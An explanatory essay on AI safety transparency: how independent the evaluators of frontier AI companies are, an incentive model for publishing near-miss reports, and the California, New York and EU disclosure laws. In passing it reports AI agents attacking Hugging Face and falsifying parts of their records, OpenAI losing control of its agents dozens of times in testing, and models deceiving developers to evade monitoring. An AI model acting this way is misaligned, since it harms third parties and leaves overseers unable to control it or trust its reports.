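SE Gyges, a blogger, argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the task. His last objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident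 examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks don't choose their examiners and can't remove them.

METR's record is some evidence that its ties have not silenced it. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. The critical review did no obvious harm to the relationship, but one case can't show what would happen after a truly damaging review. METR and Redwood Research admitted that fear of deterring companies had affected how they wrote up the Hugging Face investigation.

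Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research. thezvi cites a report in The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. That work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that mainly helps the company's own researchers shouldn't count as an independent check on them. To judge Faculty's independence, readers would need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic, since the Forum's first condition rules out significant commercial ties.

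The Forum's rules on conflicts of interest are clearest about ownership, business and payment. They cover friendships, shared offices and the hope of a future job at the company only through a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. The signatories also include leaders of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, whose organisations stand to get the work if companies agree. They signed in a personal capacity. People with conflicts can still propose good rules, but somebody outside the evaluation business should help write the final version.

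OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators and decide whether to work with them more closely. Rumman Chowdhury, who signed the letter and is chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Secure funding of the kind the Forum wants would let an evaluator keep paying its staff after publishing a harsh report, but the company could still cancel their passes.

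## Why do companies and researchers who favour openness still hold back?

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed outside scrutiny and then negotiated limits on it. They may have been insincere, but ordinary incentives could lead a sincere company to do the same. A company that discloses a problem bears most of the burden itself, while everyone benefits, including its rivals.

### Two companies and a near miss

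Suppose two AI companies each have a near miss and must decide whether to publish a report on it. Each published report is worth 2 to each company, including the publisher, because both can learn from it. The publisher loses 3 through staff time, legal risk and bad press. If both publish, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one publishes, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2.

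Suppose publishing a report costs a company 3 and is worth 2 to every company, including the publisher. If there are two companies, each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both published. The lost benefit grows with the number of companies. Among ten companies, a single report would be worth 20 in total, yet its publisher would still lose 1.

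Different rules lead to different choices. The table shows what one company gets under three of them.

| Rule | Rival publishes: publish / stay silent | Rival stays silent: publish / stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read the reports | 1 / 2 | −1 / 0 |
| Only contributors can read them | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Anyone can read them, and silence costs 1.5 | 1 / 0.5 | −1 / −1.5 |

If only contributors can read the reports, a company benefits from publishing when its rival does too, but it will still stay silent if it doubts that the rival will publish. With a penalty of 1.5 for silence, publishing is the better choice in every case. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, as would a grant covering more than 1 of the 3.

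A penalty works only if someone can find out that a company hid a near miss. If outsiders discover one hidden near miss in ten, a penalty that would have to exceed 1 if detection were certain has to exceed 10. Companies could also get into a contributors' pool by submitting something trivial. The example also assumes that a company must publish its report to benefit from it, but a company can learn a good deal from its own mistakes in private. If it could get the full benefit of 2 that way, limiting access would no longer be enough, and the penalty would have to exceed 3.

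The example also leaves out some reasons to publish. Companies deal with each other for years, so one can stop sharing if another does, and the public benefits from the reports too. The cost of 3 combines several drawbacks, some with much better evidence than others.

### What disclosure costs a company

When a company reports a mistake so that others can avoid it, the report can also help someone sue the company. Anthropic warned investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning shows that Anthropic is worried about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that publishing reports makes them more likely.

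Medicine offers better evidence, but it is mixed. The physicians' survey that Wei and Heim cite suggests that fear of lawsuits discourages reporting. But after the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its errors and offering compensation, its monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters, according to *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010). Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, and a private apology with an offer of money is different from a public report. Still, the result suggests that candour does not always lead to more lawsuits.

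Companies understandably fear losing customers if they disclose safety problems. Two business clients supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the quarter when it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers that growth slow by the company's standards and mostly blames stronger competition from other models. Growth might have been faster without the disclosure, but customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers.

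A stock-market listing forces a company to disclose more while giving it a reason to sound reassuring. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out, but that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus.

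thezvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus so that it would sound like a normal company. News reporters found the same pages alarming, so the judgement depends on what a reader expected. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, has a different complaint, that Anthropic wrote at length about what could go wrong for shareholders and said little about the risks to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

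There is less evidence that rivals gain from a company's safety disclosures. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* quotes Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that some competitors would be delighted if the company slowed down, and would use the slowdown to recruit people who want to win. But he was talking about slower development, which concedes far more to rivals than a report about a forgotten password does.

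A rival's silence about safety tests can also make other companies less careful. In December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model whose system card mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledges that the company may have run tests without publishing them, but argues that such silence strengthens the case for American companies to cut corners.

Bad publicity is the best documented of these drawbacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model in a large cyberattack with little human oversight. Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. A month earlier, the White House adviser David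 Sacks had accused one of Anthropic's founders of fear-mongering for the same purpose. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders were sincere. But the suspicion isn't absurd, because a company that sells itself as the responsible one does benefit from warnings about AI.

A company that discloses an incident is certain to face questions about it, but if it stays silent, the incident may never come out. Silence can still lead to bad publicity, as OpenAI found when Reuters revealed what the company's agents had done to a German wiki.

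Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If its executives believe this, they have the same reason nuclear utilities had to help rivals avoid accidents. They also have a less admirable reason to hope that rivals keep any accidents quiet.

### What employers let researchers publish

A researcher may want to publish a finding that her employer would rather keep private. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made publication harder. It had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and was reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini model look worse than competitors' models. Google DeepMind replied that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A fixed delay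 protects a commercial lead for a limited time. Blocking an unflattering comparison is harder to defend because it leaves customers and other researchers with a false impression of the model.

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. The American Bazaar says he reportedly told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated because the company had grown more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. OpenAI told Wired, which had reported the dispute, that its economists did rigorous work and that it had widened the scope of their research. This reply doesn't settle the matter, because a company could widen its research and still hold back the least welcome results.

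Outsiders can't count papers that never appeared. Each company could publish how many papers its staff submitted for internal approval each year, and how many of those it delayed or refused. It could give these totals without revealing anything about the research.

Researchers who would rather leave than stay quiet may lose a lot of money. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", he gave up his equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees normally lose shares they have not yet earned when they leave, so this need not have been a punishment for speaking out. But the prospect of losing them just before a stock-market listing could keep a worried colleague from resigning. Coxon's posts did reach more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning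 about dangers of AI development* (2026).

### Pressures on university researchers

University researchers don't need a company's approval to publish, but many rely on companies for money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four prominent universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be traced had received support from large technology companies. It compares this to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The study shows how common the funding is, but not how often it changes a conclusion. Companies may also prefer to fund people who already agree with them.

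Access to computing power may matter more than grants. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Academics who want to study the inside of such a model usually need its developer's permission, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

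Academic careers create a similar problem even when no company is involved. Navaie argues that AI research rewards novelty and rapid publication but offers little reward for negative results or attempts to refute other people's work. Only one of the ten papers in his pilot met his test for complete reporting. In a separate audit, he found that none of eight influential papers scored any points for the principle that covers reporting failures. He chose those eight himself, and a second person scored only three of them, so the results are weak evidence about the whole field.

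Suppose a doctoral student spends three months repeating a well-known safety experiment. If she gets the same result, reviewers may say she has found nothing new. If she gets a different one, she has to persuade them that the mistake was not hers. She would have a better chance of publishing if she spent the time on a new method. Her check would help everyone who relies on the experiment, but she would be at a disadvantage, like a company that publishes when its competitors don't.

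### When openness pays

AI companies have some incentive to be transparent about whether they keep their safety commitments, although Futurism's *OpenAI Insiders Say They're Being Silenced About Danger* quotes Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying in 2024 that they had "no incentive" to do so. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI companies worry that looking like the bad guys will make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. But a company can acquire that reputation without publishing its near misses, so this is only indirect evidence that openness helps recruitment.

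According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. He has a commercial interest in saying this because his company sells such models. Better evidence is that companies supplying businesses score high on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their customers may be asking for the information, though the index can't show that disclosure has won contracts.

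Openness might also make it cheaper to borrow money. Sengupta (1998), in *Corporate Disclosure Quality and the Cost of Debt*, found that American firms paid less interest on new debt if analysts rated their disclosure highly. But the analysts rated disclosure to investors, not disclosure of accidents, and well-run firms may both disclose more and be safer to lend to. It is unclear whether Anthropic's safety reports have lowered its interest payments.

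Insurers already reward good inspection ratings in nuclear power, but they may not be ready to do so in AI. According to Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insurers may lack the capacity or expertise to cover its risks because they have little past experience with them. Published reports of near misses would help fill that gap. But insurers could also use one company's reports to set premiums for rivals that publish nothing, so the publisher would again be doing work that everyone could use.

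### Does one company's example move its rivals?

Navaie calls the reluctance to go first "a classic coordination failure" and suggests three ways round it:

- Conferences could refuse major safety papers that lack the material needed to repeat the work, a report from people who tried to break the result, and a list of remaining uncertainties.
- Funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.
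- Regulators and large customers could ask for the same evidence before they approve or buy a system.

Rejection by a conference works like the penalty in the example, a grant reduces the cost of 3, and a customer who demands openness makes it profitable. Navaie admits that none of these would remove the disadvantage for a company that competes purely on capability. Conference rejection also has no effect on work that a company never submits. Since the extra work would be hardest for small research groups, he wants them to get replication funding, shared tests and free computing power.

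A company that publishes voluntarily may still oppose penalties for those that don't. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have stopped American states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state law, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Anthropic may sincerely prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. But unless the national rule required as much disclosure as the state laws, overriding them would return companies to the situation described in the first row of the table.

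Amodei has long defended Anthropic's place at the frontier as part of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer's safety advances spread to its rivals. Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left the company about three months earlier, disputed this in an open letter on 1 December 2026. He wrote that when you have alienated the people you want to influence, it is "difficult to lead them by example", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival* (2026). He complained that Amodei had dismissed an important OpenAI safety disclosure in a single sentence. If he is right, OpenAI got little credit for its disclosure even from a rival that campaigns for openness.

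Zarkesh also thinks the distrust sustains itself. In IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report on the letter, he argues that Anthropic keeps building more powerful models largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, and that this gives it a reason to keep thinking the worst of its competitors. This is one former employee's impression, though he also praised the company's research and its work on regulation.

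OpenAI followed Anthropic's example in embedding evaluators, though on narrower terms, which is some evidence against him. It fits Karnofsky's view that rivals might copy safety measures if they were practical and not too burdensome.

Anthropic, too, has been more willing to act alone when the sacrifice is modest. thezvi reads its prospectus as a promise to admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. At the start of December, however, Amodei announced several steps to slow development of Anthropic's next models.

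Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. In the first row of the table, talking would achieve little, because each company gains by staying silent even if it fully trusts the other to publish. Talking could achieve much more if they first agreed to share reports only with contributors, since each company would then publish if it believed the other would.

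## What does the law require AI developers to disclose, and can it change a culture?

In the example of the two companies, a large enough penalty for silence made publishing the better choice whatever the rival did. Legislators can impose such a penalty on a whole industry. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to disclose safety information. The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

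### Four laws compared

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a reportable incident. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

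Most details in the table come from Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide that METR published for company staff. The laws measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | California: developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office exempts them |
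| What they publish | California: a safety framework and reports on new models. New York: a more detailed framework | Summaries of frameworks and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full versions |
| Which incidents they report | All three states: mainly incidents that have already caused harm | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches |
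| Deadline | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Whistleblowers | California: no retaliation against risk staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company | Signatories promise not to retaliate against people who inform the authorities; from August 2026 EU law also protects employees with EU contracts |
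| Outside audits | California: not required | Signatories use independent evaluators, except for models "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones |
| Maximum fine | California: $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | California: January 2026. New York: 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

Under SB 53, a company largely decides what to promise. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the promises some force and also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

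The whistleblower rules partly answer the master's student's question about whom she was supposed to go to. In California, a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel for its risk staff and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. State law also forbids retaliation against any employee in California, whatever her job, for telling a government agency or a suitable manager about something she reasonably believes breaches SB 53. A false public statement about catastrophic risk could be such a breach. Neither rule mentions journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher who took her concern to METR could not count on protection.

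### The attack that nobody had to report

On 10 August 2026, an official from the California office that receives incident reports told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains how this could happen. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and one of these requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company therefore has to answer several hard questions before it is required to report, even though the report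 is supposed to help others answer them.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had falsified parts of their records, which strengthens the case that they acted deceptively. Whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe is still disputable. A spokesperson for the California office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

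The European rules go further, requiring companies to analyse an incident's root cause in their reports, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and then send a final report. OpenAI sent the EU's regulators a report on the German wiki. But these rules also focus mainly on serious incidents. In the invented near miss, the agent read one table and changed nothing, so the company would probably not have to report it under either California's rules or the EU's.

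In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. After the summer's incidents, the company asked the state to toughen SB 53, which it had also fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Promises and proposals in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no statute backs it, so no agency can fine a company for ignoring it.

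The administration has meanwhile tried to stop states from writing their own rules. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's transparency bill, and the bill died there (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). Congress can override them, which lawyers call *preemption*.

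Technology companies want preemption because following many different state rules is expensive. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. We can learn very little from this estimate about what it costs a frontier developer to report an incident.

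The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte and that the new version would expand incident reporting. With a Republican still in the White House, the bill's prospects are uncertain.

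### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained a copy of the draft federal bill that Wiblin criticised, and on 16 October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the bill (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the developers. In return, the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

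Under the leaked draft, the federal government could block a model only if there was an imminent risk of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could request the order, and only from a federal court in Washington. According to Wiblin, each order would expire after 45 days. As written, the draft would let states keep their own power to halt a dangerous model. It lists that power among those states would lose, but doesn't connect the clause to the part that overrides state law.

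Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's earlier proposals as a bill, and that the catastrophe thresholds came from California law. He said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't limit regulation. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. He promised clearer wording on states' power to set standards for evaluators and to regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

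Cimino also said that the draft bill would require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If the bill works as he describes, it would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not, so it may be stricter on this point than the laws it would displace. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, says the bill is weaker than some state laws in other ways, including reporting deadlines and the rules on models that companies use internally.

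thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collects other reactions. Bores also points out that in June Anthropic had opposed preemption unless federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own framework, which he thinks the draft fails to do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found some sensible parts, but thinks the bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they are now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had proposed, and he liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. He would still prefer a stronger bill. Because the draft has no government licensing of auditors, he expects them to compete for customers by offering the least bothersome audit.

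Bullock also sees a legitimate reason to restrict the power to halt models, since a hostile president could abuse it. Anthropic has some cause for concern, because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But that risk doesn't explain why California should lose the right to ask for an incident report. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same federal court, so the decision to act wouldn't depend on one federal official.

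### Does compulsion produce candour or paperwork?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure think a minimum requirement would keep candour from putting companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena observe that, while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. If every company had to report the same events, filing a report would no longer make a company look unusually dangerous.

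Sceptics expect symbolic compliance. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that, to appear legitimate, organisations adopt the procedures society expects but keep them separate from their everyday work. Kroll and colleagues likewise warn that risk management can become an end in itself. They describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already been proven in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots.

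Experience in other industries supports both views. Complaints of identity theft fell after states made companies report data breaches, but almost no cases of patient harm in hospitals reached state reporting systems. One likely reason is that people eventually notice when their identity is stolen, whereas hospital staff often saw harm as routine.

Who receives the reports also matters. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has less reason to avoid such reports because it doesn't regulate anyone. It lets outside experts and interested parties join its investigations, and companies are more willing to take part because they gain access to information about the accident.

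There has been little enforcement in AI to judge. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then turned to older laws. His office, which had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

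The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Attorney General Bonta also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, was cooperating with the attorney general, and was being singled out for a problem every major AI developer had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

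Bonta, who has the power to investigate, says he learned of more than 80 incidents in a year when SB 53 did not even require a report on the Hugging Face attack. But he accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, even a subpoena may not get an outsider much information unless a court is willing to enforce it.

### Documents and checks

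Companies themselves write the frameworks, model reports and incident summaries that the law requires, and a badly designed reporting requirement may discourage them from looking for problems. Every three months, large developers in California must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires reports on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to assess less.

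Other duties let someone check whether a document is true. Under the EU's Code, evaluators should have adequate access to a new model before its release, and the recommended minimum is 20 business days. Where security allows, this may include the model's chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. The evaluators should also have enough staff and computing power. These provisions come much closer than California's to what embedded evaluators have asked for. But the wording leaves room for argument about what access is "appropriate", and the EU has had enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to tell whether companies will comply in earnest.

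Documents are still useful to people who check on companies. Bonta can accuse OpenAI of misleading the public only because the company made public claims about its safety. The same kind of lawsuit might help enforce promises made under the White House accord, if a company falsely claimed to be keeping them. Public claims would be easier to check if the law required companies to list every change to their frameworks, as Zhu recommends.

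Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code requires independent reviewers to compare a random sample of agents' logs with a company's incident reports, as the hospital inspectors did with patients' records. Under such a rule, a company could still treat its incident reports as paperwork, but reviewers might find the incidents it left out.
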